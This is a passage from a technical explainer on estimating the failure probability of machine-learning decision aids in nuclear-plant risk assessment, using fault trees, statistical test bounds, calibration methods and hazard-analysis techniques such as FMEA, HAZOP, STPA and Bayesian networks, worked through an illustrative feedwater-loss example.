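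The sensors cause 0.0001 of the backup's 0.001 failure probability, or 10% of its failures. Assume the advice is always wrong in those cases and wrong 5% of the time in the rest. The probability of wrong advice once the backup has failed is then

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.145$$

and the core damage frequency becomes

$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times (0.855 \times 0.003 + 0.145 \times 0.3) \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-6} \text{ a year}$$

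This is 2.6 times the earlier result with the aid and 4.6 times the result without it.

The cut sets show what has changed. If *W* stands for the three original causes of wrong advice, the backup fails and the advice is wrong when

$$(V + S + P_1 \cdot P_2) \cdot (S + W) = S + (V + P_1 \cdot P_2) \cdot W$$

The sensor fault appears in both brackets but only once in the result, because *S* and *S* is *S*. The new cut set therefore has only three events: the loss of feedwater, the sensor fault and the operators' failure after wrong advice. It contributes 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.3, or 3.0 per million reactor-years, which is about 65% of the total.

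Testing the aid would hardly reveal the problem, because the sensor fault is present only one time in 10,000 and raises the aid's overall error rate from 5% to about 5.01%. These extra errors are harmful because they happen when the backup has failed too. A better model would not help much. Closing the training gap would lower the frequency from 4.6 to 3.8 per million, whereas giving the aid its own sensors would bring it back to 1.8. Even a model that made no other mistakes would do more harm than good if more than 2.4% of the backup's failures came from a sensor that the backup and the aid shared.

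The tree gives the right answer only if the analyst enters the shared sensor as the same event in both places. If the sensor has two names, as in the power supply example from the section on design, the calculation treats it as two independent faults. Vesely and colleagues describe a way to search for shared causes. Analysts label each basic event with properties such as its location, manufacturer and energy source, then look for cut sets whose events all share a label. The search could miss this case, because the backup and the wrong advice would share the label "level sensors" but the loss of feedwater and the operators' response would not. Analysts would also have to look for pairs of events that share a label, and include labels for input signals and training data, which are not among the handbook's examples.

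According to the handbook, if every cut set needs at least two failures and analysts wrongly assume those failures are independent, the true risk may be much higher than the calculated risk. The results are then useful for comparing designs but not as absolute figures. Human failures can also depend on one another, and Hamza writes that the Reactor Safety Study already treated some of them as linked.

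The comparison with unaided operators includes a simplification that counts against the aid. It keeps their failure probability at 0.01 even when the level sensors are wrong, on the assumption that they have other indications, such as the flow from the auxiliary pumps. If the false level misled them too and they failed 30% of the time in those cases, the frequency without the aid would be

$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times (0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.3) = 3.9 \times 10^{-6} \text{ a year}$$

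The aid would then raise the risk by less than a fifth. Most of the increase would come from the sensor, and the plant would need a better level measurement whether or not it used the aid.

### Published trees with software and learned components

In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* (2022), Bao, Shorthill and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory added software failures, including ones that affect several redundant parts at once, to fault trees for a digital protection system and its operator displays. They then ran these trees through a generic model of a pressurised water reactor. They stress that this was a demonstration with very limited design and test data, and they list control systems that use AI as a future application.

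*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) gives a fault tree from medicine that does include a learned component. It covers a generic process in which a model marks organs or tumours in a scan and physicians use the result to decide on treatment. The top event is the wrong treatment of a patient, which can follow from a wrong prescription or from a mistake in carrying out a correct one. An AND gate below the wrong prescription requires both that the model's output is wrong and that the physicians do not recognise the error. The output can be wrong because the input or the model is faulty, and an OR gate joins these two causes.

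This has the same structure as the wrong-advice branch in the feedwater example. The medical tree has no probabilities, but Mercolli and colleagues also score each failure from 1 to 10 for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. A model that is not robust gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest in their example. They made up the scores for illustration, like the figures in the feedwater example. Because of the AND gate, they would lower the detection score in a second round if the physicians' review reliably caught the model's errors. They say a clinic could then, in principle, focus all its quality checks on that review, but they recommend more than one barrier.

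Mercolli and colleagues describe AND gates as a safety feature, which is true compared with an aid that acts alone. In the feedwater example, an aid that controlled the cooling itself would fail 5% of the time, assuming it carried out right decisions perfectly. With operators between the aid and the cooling, the failure probability drops to about 1.8%, but operators without any aid fail only 1% of the time. A plant deciding whether to install the aid therefore has to compare operators who use it with operators who work without it, as well as with the aid acting alone.

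The medical gate can have the same weakness as the shared level sensor, because the physicians look at the same scan that the model analysed. If the data transfer to the model loses part of the scan, the physicians may still have the complete version and notice the mistake. But a poor image from the scanner could mislead both the model and the physicians, and multiplying two separate probabilities would then make the wrong prescription look rarer than it is.

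## How likely is a learned component to fail when it is needed?

The feedwater example uses an assumed figure of 5% for how often the aid gives wrong advice in accidents. The aid does more harm than good unless this figure is below about 2.4%, so a plant would need a figure for its own aid. Analysts cannot copy the accuracy that a developer reports into a fault tree, because it usually comes from a different mix of situations than the accident in which operators would rely on the aid.

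### Failure on demand

Engineers rate standby equipment by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not do its job when the plant needs it. The demand on a pump is a start signal, while the demand on the aid in the example is a loss of main feedwater with a failed backup. Analysts also have to define what counts as a failure, because a wrong diagnosis may be harmless if it lasts half a second but harmful if it persists while the crew chooses a procedure.

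The probability depends on which situations the model meets and how often, which software engineers call the *operational profile*. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, adapt failure on demand to classifiers. Their measure is the probability of misclassification per random input:

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\text{Op}(x)\,dx$$

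Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the model misclassifies input *x* and 0 otherwise, and Op(*x*) describes how likely *x* is to be the next input. λ is therefore an average error in which common inputs count for more than rare ones. Changing the profile Op changes λ, even if the model stays the same.

The difference can be large. For example, the aid that shares its level sensors with the backup pumps is always wrong when the sensors read too high, but wrong only 5% of the time otherwise (illustrative figures, as before).

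| Mix of situations | Share with a false level reading | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| Accidents in which the backup has failed | 10% | 14.5% |
| Test set with equal numbers of stuck valves, double pump failures and false level readings | 33.3% | 36.7% |

The 14.5% is the figure to use in the fault tree. The third row matters because developers often balance their data this way. Dong and colleagues note that developers want the model to do well in every category and may not know the operational profile when they train it.

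*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) suggests that a classifier's failure probability could depend on the situation, much as hardware can fail more often at some temperatures than at others. The paper also points out that the computer running the model can break down, which an accuracy figure does not account for.

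### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a component passes *n* tests without a failure. If its true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A component worse than this limit would pass all *n* tests less than one time in 20.

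| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 255 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, since a perfect model that passes 100 tests gets the same 3% as a model that would have failed the 101st. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. If the developers repair the model after a failure, the count of tests starts again, because the earlier tests were of a different model. The safety standard IEC 61508 describes a similar statistical method for conventional software, and Kaindl and Kramer stress that it applies only to previous use of exactly the same software.

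The formula also requires tests that are independent and represent the situations the component will face. Both conditions are easy to violate.

### 255 tests or 510,000?

In its main test, the DARE filter described earlier let no wrong prediction through in 255 simulated accidents with 2,000 time steps each. If every time step counted as an independent test, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3/510,000, or about 0.0006%.

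But the time steps are only a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring steps are nearly the same test. Errors also come in long runs, such as the one of about 500 time steps in the accident that Shorthill and colleagues show in detail, so counting each step separately can count one problem up to 500 times.

Counting accidents instead gives 3/255, or about 1.2%, which is 2,000 times as high. This is the limit on the chance that a similar accident contains at least one wrong prediction that the filter accepts. It is also closer to what a fault tree needs, since the demand in the tree is an accident and not a tenth of a second. (The researchers do not claim either limit.)

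The same problem affects the network without the filter, which got 16% of its predictions wrong. Those errors could be every prediction in 41 of the 255 accidents, or they could be spread over all 255. The published totals therefore show only that between 16% and 100% of the accidents had at least one wrong prediction.

Even 255 may overstate the evidence, because the accidents all come from one simulator and differ only in how far and how fast one pump slows down and how strongly the other compensates. The 1.2% applies only to accidents drawn from the same ranges in the same proportions. It does not cover a sodium leak, or errors in the simulator, which would affect all 255 tests alike.

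### Adding up the input space piece by piece

Few plants could run thousands of independent accident tests, so researchers have looked for other ways to get a number. One way is to test how a model behaves in the neighbourhood of each known input. Dong and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
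2. They estimate from operational data how likely the next input is to fall into each cell (Op<sub>*i*</sub>).
3. They feed the model random inputs from each cell and record the share it gets wrong (λ<sub>*i*</sub>).
4. They add up the results, weighted by how likely each cell is:

$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

The third step has to compare the output with the correct label, because a model that always outputs "normal operation" is useless even though small changes to its input never change its output.

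On a small artificial problem with two inputs and 62,500 cells, the method estimated an error rate of 0.49%, but the model misclassified 1.8% of its test data. On another, the estimate was 0.83% and the test error 8.0%. Cells without data probably explain part of the gap. Nobody knows the correct label in those cells, so the method uses the label the model gives most often in each one. If the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method therefore counts no errors there.

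The reported upper limit for the first problem is also 0.49%, barely above the estimate. Applying the paper's formula to the variance in the same table would instead give about 0.9%. Both figures are well below the test error, because the limit covers random variation in the estimates but not the chance that the method's assumptions are wrong.

Some of these assumptions would be harder to meet in accident diagnosis. Dividing each of 41 signals into only ten ranges would create 10<sup>41</sup> cells. Compressing the inputs and testing a random sample of cells, as the method does for images, could help here too. The first step also assumes a gap between classes, which exists in common image datasets but not between a "medium" and a "large" pipe break. The method cautiously treats a cell with conflicting labels as always wrong, so many cells on such boundaries would raise the estimate.

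### Generalisation bounds

A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a model can be on new data than on its training data. Kaindl and Kramer give the typical form, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{true}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{training}} + f(H, D, \delta)$$

*H* is the set of all models that training could have produced, and *D* is the training data. The second term grows with the size of *H*, because a very flexible model can fit its training data by luck. A textbook version for *M* possible models and *n* independent examples is

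$$f = \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A small network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2<sup>32,000</sup> possible versions, so ln *M* is about 22,000. With 10,000 examples, *f* is 1.05. The bound then guarantees only that the network is wrong at most 105% of the time, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

Researchers have found much tighter bounds, but Kaindl and Kramer reported in 2020 that a promising one for deep networks was still orders of magnitude above the measured error. The bound did rank models in roughly the right order, so it could help developers choose between them. Kaindl and Kramer hope that engineers will eventually use such bounds in the hazard analysis of a whole system, but they call their proposal a vision.

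The main limitation is that the guarantee covers only new data from the same source as the training data, and a tighter formula would not change this. Developers can break this condition even by improving the data. For example, if they find the bound too loose and add unusual accidents to the training set, it no longer has the mix of situations that the plant will produce.

### Estimating what the data leave out

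None of these methods measures how often the plant will meet a situation that is missing from the data. Good–Turing estimation, which grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War, does this with a simple count. If *n* records contain *f*<sub>1</sub> types of event that occur exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about

$$B \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, suppose we remove one record at random. Its type will be missing from the remaining records only if it was the only record of that type. This happens with probability *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*, where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types that appear once and *n* is the number of records. If 30 of 200 event reports describe something that appears only once, about 15% of future events should be of a new type.

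Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use this idea to split a model's accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{Accuracy} = (1-B)\,A_{\text{familiar}} + B\,A_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

If the model is right 98% of the time on familiar events and 50% of the time on new ones, its overall accuracy is 91% when *B* is 15%. Raising its accuracy on familiar events to 100% would add less than two percentage points. The paper also proposes a version that weights each situation by its consequences, which would suit a plant where the rarest events can be the worst.

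The researchers also count situations with only a few records as poorly covered. In detailed data from body-worn motion sensors, situations with fewer than five records made up about 95% of the total. The result was similar for 275 hospital admissions. These percentages depend heavily on how finely the situations are divided. In one dataset, 14 activities became 78 situations when the researchers also divided them by sensor tilt and movement intensity. A plant could similarly count "pump failure" as one type of event or as fifty.

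The results in the paper also come from observed frequencies, not from the Good–Turing formula. A situation that never occurred has an observed frequency of zero, so this calculation leaves out new events, whose probability Good–Turing estimates.

The larger problem for accident diagnosis is that the formula needs a random sample of plant events, but developers choose which accidents to simulate. If they run 100 versions of each of 17 accidents, no type occurs only once, so the estimated chance of a new type is zero, even if a plant could have an eighteenth. Event reports from real plants would be a better basis, although they contain very few severe accidents.

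### Calibrated uncertainty

A model can also report how unsure it is. Its confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90%. For predicted quantities such as temperatures, Wu and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction. Developers set aside *n* cases that the model did not train on, calculate the error in each and sort the errors by size. For a 95% interval, the margin *m* on either side of a new prediction is the error at position

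$$k = \lceil 0.95\,(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases, *m* is the 95th smallest error. If that is 12 °C, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 12 °C. The method works with any model and needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, but high confidence takes a lot of data. A 95% interval needs at least 19 cases and a 99.9% interval at least 999.

The 95% is an average over all cases. Suppose 1% of cases are accidents, and the interval contains the true value in 96% of the normal cases but in none of the accidents. It would still contain the true value in 0.99 × 96%, or just over 95%, of all cases. The guarantee fails if new cases differ systematically from the ones the developers set aside.

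The basic version gives every prediction the same margin. In a test by Wu and colleagues on artificial data, that margin was too wide where the data varied little and too narrow where they varied a lot. A variant that adjusts the margin did better, but only when a second model predicted the size of the errors well.

The researchers also compared three other methods on measurements from SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa. All three predicted the distribution of neutrons along a fuel assembly well, but their 95% intervals differed in width. An ensemble of networks gave the narrowest intervals and may underestimate the uncertainty where the data vary most. The method with the widest intervals may overestimate it in stable regions. A failure probability calculated from one of these intervals would therefore depend on the method used.

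### From closeness to reliability

Shorthill and colleagues have a more direct proposal for nuclear plants. They average DARE's closeness score, which runs from 0 to 1, over many cases, multiply it by the model's performance in training and call the result the model's reliability:

$$R = Q \times \bar{\mu}$$

With a training performance *Q* of 0.98 and a mean closeness score μ̄ of 0.95, the reliability is 0.93, which implies that about 7% of predictions fail.

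They first tried a formula from conventional reliability engineering, in which the chance of survival declines with use. After *u* predictions it gives

$$R(u) = Q\, e^{-(1-Q\mu)\,u}$$

With perfect training performance and a closeness score of 0.95, reliability falls to 61% after ten predictions and below 1% after 100, a number reached in ten seconds in the loss-of-flow test. The researchers found the reliability curve problematic because it was erratic, as every new input has its own score, and because it showed the model getting worse with use, although software does not wear out.

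The exponential formula gives the approximate chance of getting *u* predictions in a row right if errors are independent, not the chance that the next prediction is right. Because errors come in long runs, assuming independence makes the model look much worse here than it is. In the count of 510,000 tests, the same assumption made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred formula may be incomplete too. It includes only training performance and how well the data cover new inputs, but sensor drift or a change in the plant can also alter reliability considerably. They call the result a preliminary estimate and recommend calculating the score for each prediction during operation. They also warn that the filter would be too strict for models that learn from physical equations, because such models may work well far from their training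 data.

### Is the closeness score a probability?

If the score were the probability that a prediction is right, about 70% of predictions with a score of 0.7 would be right. The published results are not detailed enough to check this directly, but they make it doubtful that the score is a probability. In the main test, the filter accepted 383,643 predictions with scores above 0.5, and all of them were right. If their average score was 0.8, for instance, about 77,000 should have been wrong. Of the predictions it rejected, 37% were right. In one of the hotter accidents, correct predictions got scores near zero because no similar training data existed.

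Shorthill and colleagues argue that a correct prediction made without nearby data could be a coincidence and does not deserve trust. That is a good reason for a filter to reject it, but the score therefore measures how much evidence supports a prediction, not how often such predictions are right.

The score also depends on settings that have no effect on the network. The user chooses how quickly it should fall with distance, and DARE offers five curves for this. Suppose the three nearest training points all differ from a new case by 2 °C in one temperature and match it in everything else. With the settings of the main test and the stricter ones, the formulas in the report give these scores:

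| Curve | Main setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (the default) | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Linear | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Gaussian | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Cosine | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Top-hat | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No curve was clearly better than the others in preliminary tests. But the network's prediction is the same in all ten cases, so its chance of being right cannot be both 28% and 100%. The other factor, *Q*, can also cause trouble because the report allows it to be an F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy and is not a probability either.

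Developers could turn the score into a probability by counting how often predictions in each range of scores are right on new accidents. The result would hold only for that mix of accidents, and they would again have to count accidents rather than time steps. For the main test, that count again gives the 1.2% limit, which doesn't use the closeness formula.

### How analysts estimate failures of conventional software

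The same report describes BAHAMAS, a method for conventional software that has little or no test data. It starts from the mistakes people make during development:

1. Analysts list the tasks in each of six stages, from the first concept to installation and maintenance.
2. They give each task a human error probability and add these up to get the chance that the stage introduces a defect.
3. They reduce this chance according to how many times people reviewed the work and how many of the recommended checks they made.
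4. They use records of past defects to estimate which types remain and how each type makes software fail, for example by sending a command too late.

Leaving out the breakdown in the last step, one stage contributes

$$h\, e^{-4CR}$$

to the failure probability, where *h* is the chance of introducing a defect, *C* the share of checks made and *R* the average number of reviews. Ten tasks with an error probability of 0.006 each give an *h* of 0.06. One complete review lowers this to 0.0011, and a second lowers it to 0.00002. If a single review covers only half the checks, 0.008 remains.

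These numbers also depend on strong assumptions. The error probabilities come from THERP, a method for plant operators, because the researchers found none for software development. They chose the exponential formula themselves and say that their results do not include the uncertainty from this choice. They also make the cautious assumption that every remaining defect causes a failure.

Parts of the method could apply to a learned component. People write the software that scales its inputs and connects it to the sensors, so BAHAMAS could help estimate the probability of the interface fault in the feedwater tree. People can also make mistakes when they label data, and others can review the labels.

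The training gap is harder to quantify. It can exist even if everyone did their tasks correctly, because nobody thought of a certain accident or had data on it, so there may be no human error to put a probability on. Reviewers also cannot check a network's weights step by step against requirements, as they can with code. BAHAMAS draws on more than 5,000 classified software defects, and none of the sources here offers a comparable record for learned components. An analyst would also need to know how often accidents fall into the gap, which depends on the operational profile, and BAHAMAS does not use that profile.

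### Can anyone defend a number?

A sceptic would say that no such figure belongs in a risk assessment, an objection older than today's learned components. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing could not establish the reliability expected of flight software, around one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Kaindl and Kramer hope to calculate failure probabilities for learned components, but write that there is no practical way to determine them for new conventional software. IEC 61508 does not require such a figure for software, and the car industry's standard relies on careful development instead.

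A sceptic has further reasons to doubt failure estimates for learned components. Showing that an aid fails in fewer than one accident in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent accidents without a failure. Only a simulator could supply that many, and any errors in the simulator would then affect the tests. The other methods all need an assumption about the operational profile, which is least certain for rare accidents. A precise-looking number could also give managers more confidence than the evidence justifies.

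One reply is that many decisions do not need a precise failure probability. If the feedwater aid did not fail in any of about 125 representative accidents, that would show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below the 2.4% limit. A large simulator study could provide that many accidents. Analysts can also vary the uncertain inputs to see which ones would change the decision.

The word "representative" still causes difficulty. Suppose the aid passes 255 tests, so its failure probability on familiar accidents is at most 1.2%, and assume that it is always wrong on unfamiliar ones. If a share *B* of accidents is unfamiliar, the overall limit is

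$$(1-B) \times 0.012 + B$$

This stays below 2.4% only if *B* is below about 1.2%. If one accident in ten is unfamiliar, the limit is 11%. A larger test set would help little, because even perfect performance on familiar accidents would leave the limit at 10%. Assuming that the aid always fails on unfamiliar accidents is pessimistic, but a better figure would require tests on accidents that the developers had not thought of.

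The sceptic therefore seems right about single figures for rare accidents, and a plant that quoted 1.2% without its conditions would mislead its regulator. But bounds are useful, especially for ruling an aid out. If an aid failed in five of 50 representative tests, its true failure probability would be above about 4% at the 95% confidence level, which would be enough to reject it in the feedwater example.

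## What do fault trees leave out, and which methods fill the gaps?

A failure probability is useful only if the fault tree includes the event it describes. Some of the ways a learned component can contribute to an accident are easy to overlook, and others are hard to represent in a tree, so engineers combine fault trees with other methods.

One case can illustrate all of them. A reactor has lost its main feedwater and the automatic backup. The crew can keep trying to restart a pump, or it can inject cold water into the reactor circuit and let steam out through relief valves. The second option releases radioactive water into the containment building, so the crew has a reason to wait. A learned component forecasts the latest time at which starting this cooling would still save the core, and advises starting 15 minutes before then. (All figures for this case are illustrative.)

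### Five limits of a fault tree

A fault tree can include only the events its analysts thought of. The feedwater tree lists an interface fault as one cause of wrong advice. If the analysts meant only bad data entering the model, they left out a display that freezes while showing "wait", which has the same effect as assigning it a probability of zero.

In a fault tree, each part either works or fails, but a forecast can be slightly wrong. Suppose the forecast is 4 minutes too long, so the crew gets the advice 11 minutes before the real limit instead of 15. That is enough for a crew that needs 10 minutes but not for one that needs 12, so no single threshold for "wrong advice" suits both. *Causal Machine Learning for Risk Informed Decision Making in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (D'Souza and Cheng, 2026) shows a similar mismatch in a pump example. Pump failure is below an OR gate, so in the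 tree a failed pump always makes the system fail. In the paper's simulated data, the system failed in only 42% of the cases with a failed pump.

Standard fault trees also leave out the order and timing of events. A failed level sensor can spoil the model's advice only if it fails before the last forecast, but an AND gate also counts later failures. If the two cases are equally likely, this doubles the apparent danger. A tree that classes advice only as "right" or "wrong" can also understate the danger, because it counts correct advice that arrives too late as right. Dynamic fault trees can represent order but are harder to solve.

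Fault trees also represent feedback loops poorly. For example, if the model advises waiting, the crew might stop the main coolant pumps because the pumps add heat. The water in the steam generators then boils away more slowly. If the model overestimates how much time this gains, it advises waiting even longer. In a fault tree, the advice to wait would be one of its own causes, which ordinary gates cannot represent. Analysts can use a separate event for each minute, but the tree then grows quickly.

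Finally, harm can arise even when every part meets its specification. For example, the specifications might allow the forecast to be off by up to 5 minutes, the display to take up to 5 minutes to update, and the crew to take up to 10 minutes to start the cooling. Together these can use up 20 minutes, but the advice allows only 15. No part has failed, so a fault tree built from component failures has no event for this.

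Once someone has thought of the frozen display or the accumulating delays, an analyst can add events for them to the fault tree. But ordinary gates represent timing, feedback loops and slightly wrong forecasts poorly, even when analysts know about them.

### Working upwards from a component's faults

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. Analysts start with one component, list the ways it can fail and work out how each failure would affect the system. They then score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores, as in the medical example in the section on fault trees.

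| Failure of the forecasting model | Effect | Scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | The crew follows its procedure without the aid | 3 × 4 × 1 | 12 |
| Level reading sticks at an old value | The model assumes too much water and advises waiting | 9 × 2 × 5 | 90 |
| Forecast is 10 minutes too long | The crew starts cooling too late | 9 × 3 × 8 | 216 |

The products help set priorities, but they are not probabilities, and a product of 216 does not mean 18 times the risk of a product of 12. Analysts using FMEA also usually consider one fault at a time, so they would probably miss the case where three acceptable delays add up. VTT, a Finnish research organisation, noted in a 2014 report that the method gives no guidance on how to identify failure modes.

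### Guidewords for each lifecycle stage

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) guides a team's search for hazards. The team combines words such as "no", "more" or "late" with a property of the system, then looks for the causes and effects of each deviation. For a learned component, the team can do this for every stage of the model lifecycle as well as for the finished product.

| Stage | Guideword | Deviation | Why the model could advise waiting too long |
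|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | No | No examples in which a relief valve also leaks | Water runs out sooner than in any example |
| Training | Less | Forecasts that are too long get less weight than their danger justifies | The model is too long as often as it is too short |
| Testing | Part of | Tests cover only part of the accident types | Large errors in the other types stay hidden |
| Integration | Late | Level readings arrive late | The model assumes more water than there is |
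| Use | Other than | The crew uses the forecast in another kind of accident | The forecast does not apply |
| Updating | Before | The plant raises its power before engineers retrain the model | The fuel gives off more heat than the model expects |

The table is an illustration, and a real study would need people who know the plant and people who built the model. The guidewords make it harder to skip a stage, but they do not guarantee a complete study.

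Dong and colleagues, whose reliability measure appeared in the previous section, combine a HAZOP extended for learned components with a quantitative fault tree. The HAZOP identifies hazards, and the fault tree helps turn a safety target for the whole system into requirements for the learned component. They suggest several principles for setting the target, one of which is that the system should be at least as safe as one without AI, or as a human doing the task. Applying this principle to the feedwater example gives the 2.4% limit on wrong advice.

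### Starting from unsafe actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of faults. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), the reasoning behind it is that many safety problems now come from unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. An STPA of the cooling case could go like this:

1. Analysts list the losses to prevent, such as core damage, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as fuel without cooling.
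2. They draw a control structure. Sensors feed the model, the model's advice appears on a display, and the crew controls the pumps and valves.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. They look for causes and write requirements that would prevent them.

The four categories in STPA's third step are awkward to apply to the model because it doesn't issue commands itself. In the 2022 report that added software failures to fault trees, Bao and colleagues therefore introduced "unsafe information flows" for parts that only process or pass on information.

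| Category | Unsafe command by the crew | Unsafe information from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Never starts the cooling | Gives no advice |
| Unneeded | Starts it after feedwater has returned | Advises starting after feedwater has returned |
| Badly timed | Starts it after the limit | Advises starting with only 8 minutes left |
| Wrong duration or value | Stops injecting water too soon | Forecasts 40 minutes when 30 remain |

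In the fourth step, analysts examine operators' understanding of the system, their procedures, and the feedback they receive. They might find that the crew thinks it has the full 15 minutes to act, whereas the designers meant part of that time to absorb forecast errors. One possible requirement, which engineers can test, is that the advice appear at least 20 minutes before the predicted limit.

VTT's report presents a more detailed STPA of the valve that shuts off the steam line in a pressurised water reactor. One unsafe action is closing the valve too late after a leak or a ruptured steam generator tube. The listed causes include a frozen screen, an operator who waits for the automatic system to handle the problem, and reluctance to cause an unnecessary and expensive shutdown. According to the analysis, a ruptured tube is also hard to detect with the normal indicators, which can delay both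 the automation and an operator counted on as its backup.

STPA can also reveal problems with safeguards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. The DARE filter described earlier rejected about a tenth of the correct predictions in its main test, so analysts using STPA would ask what the crew does if a filter withholds a correct warning to start cooling.

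*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed earlier applications of STPA to learned components and found that all of them treated a whole component as the smallest unit. Such an analysis can identify late advice as dangerous without tracing it to a gap in the training data. DeepSTPA, an extension proposed in the same paper, is meant to address this limitation.

### Turning unsafe actions into fault-tree events

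STPA produces a list of dangerous actions, but a plant's risk assessment needs events in a tree. RESHA, short for Redundancy-guided Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis, connects the two. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control*, describe seven steps:

1. Analysts sketch the system with all its redundant parts.
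2. They build a fault tree of hardware failures.
3. They use STPA to find unsafe commands at each level of redundancy.
4. They add the relevant unsafe commands to the tree as software failures.
5. They add common cause failures wherever redundant parts could send the same unsafe command.
6. They solve the tree for its minimal cut sets.
7. They look for the causes of the most critical events and try to remove them.

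The case study was a digital system that shuts down a reactor. It had a main protection system with four redundant divisions, a second automatic system, and operators in two control rooms. The top event was a failure to shut the reactor down when needed.

| What the tree includes | Fewest events in any cut set | Cut sets of that size |
|---|---|---|
| All automatic and manual means | 4 | 468 |
| Automatic means only | 2 | 52 |
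| Main protection system only | 1 | 13 |

All 13 single events in the last row are common cause failures, five in hardware and eight in software. The software failures affect four types of digital module, each of which can send the shutdown command too late or not at all. Four of the eight software failures are therefore timing failures, which a fault tree could miss if it only models whether each module works.

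The researchers assumed that all parts with the same function run identical software, so the 13 events show where the design would need diversity, not how many weaknesses an actual plant has. They also ranked cut sets by size rather than probability, which can mislead, as in the feedwater example.

Bao and colleagues later applied RESHA to an operator display modelled on one for the APR1400. This display is closer to the cooling case because it informs operators without controlling anything. The top event was operators failing to shut down the reactor when they should. The tree had 13 minimal software cut sets, which the report traces mainly to the lack of diversity between the display's two divisions. For example, the same defect could make both divisions show a core temperature below the true one, and the temperature alarms depend on the same calculation. The analysis left out the other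 displays that serve as backups in the design.

In the cooling case, RESHA would add "the advice comes too late" to the tree. If two workstations run copies of the model, RESHA would also add a single event in which both give late advice. The method does not require the software to be a learned component, and neither case study included one.

### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* can represent more states than working and failed. Each node is a variable, and arrows show which variables influence others. Each node has a table that gives the probability of its states for every combination of states of the variables that influence it. In the cooling case, the type of accident could influence the forecast error, and the error could influence whether the crew starts in time.

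| Forecast is too long by | Familiar accident (90% of cases) | Unfamiliar accident (10%) | Crew then starts too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 minutes | 96% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 3% | 30% | 10% |
| More than 10 minutes | 1% | 20% | 60% |

The crew starts too late in about 1.4% of familiar accidents and 15% of unfamiliar ones, or 2.8% overall. New evidence can also be entered into the network. If a novelty detector reliably identified the accident as unfamiliar, the estimate would rise to 15%. If an investigator knew only that a crew had started too late, the probability that the accident was unfamiliar would be about 55%.

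Networks can also separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of a hard accident, which may mislead the model and slow the crew at the same time. D'Souza and Cheng give a formula for this, in which *X* is the suspected cause, *Y* the outcome and *Z* a factor that influences both:

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The term *do*(*X* = *x*) means that something sets *X* to *x* from outside. Suppose 20% of accidents are hard, and the advice is wrong in half of the hard accidents and 2% of the easy ones. After wrong advice, crews fail in 40% of hard accidents and 10% of easy ones. Crews fail in about 36% of accidents with wrong advice, because most of those accidents are hard. But if a faulty update made the advice wrong in every accident, which is *do*(advice = wrong), crews would fail in 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%.

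The 36% is the right figure for the fault tree, which multiplies it by the probability of wrong advice. Risk achievement worth measures how much the risk would rise if the advice were always wrong, so it should be calculated with the 16%. The calculation in the feedwater example used the same failure probability for both, so it may have overstated the effect of a permanent fault.

The drawback of Bayesian networks is that they need many probabilities. A node with five influences of three states each needs a table with 243 rows, and there are hardly any data on how crews respond to wrong advice. BAHAMAS, the method for conventional software described in the previous section, uses a Bayesian network to combine its estimates, and those estimates also depend heavily on judgement.

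### Simulating the accident in time

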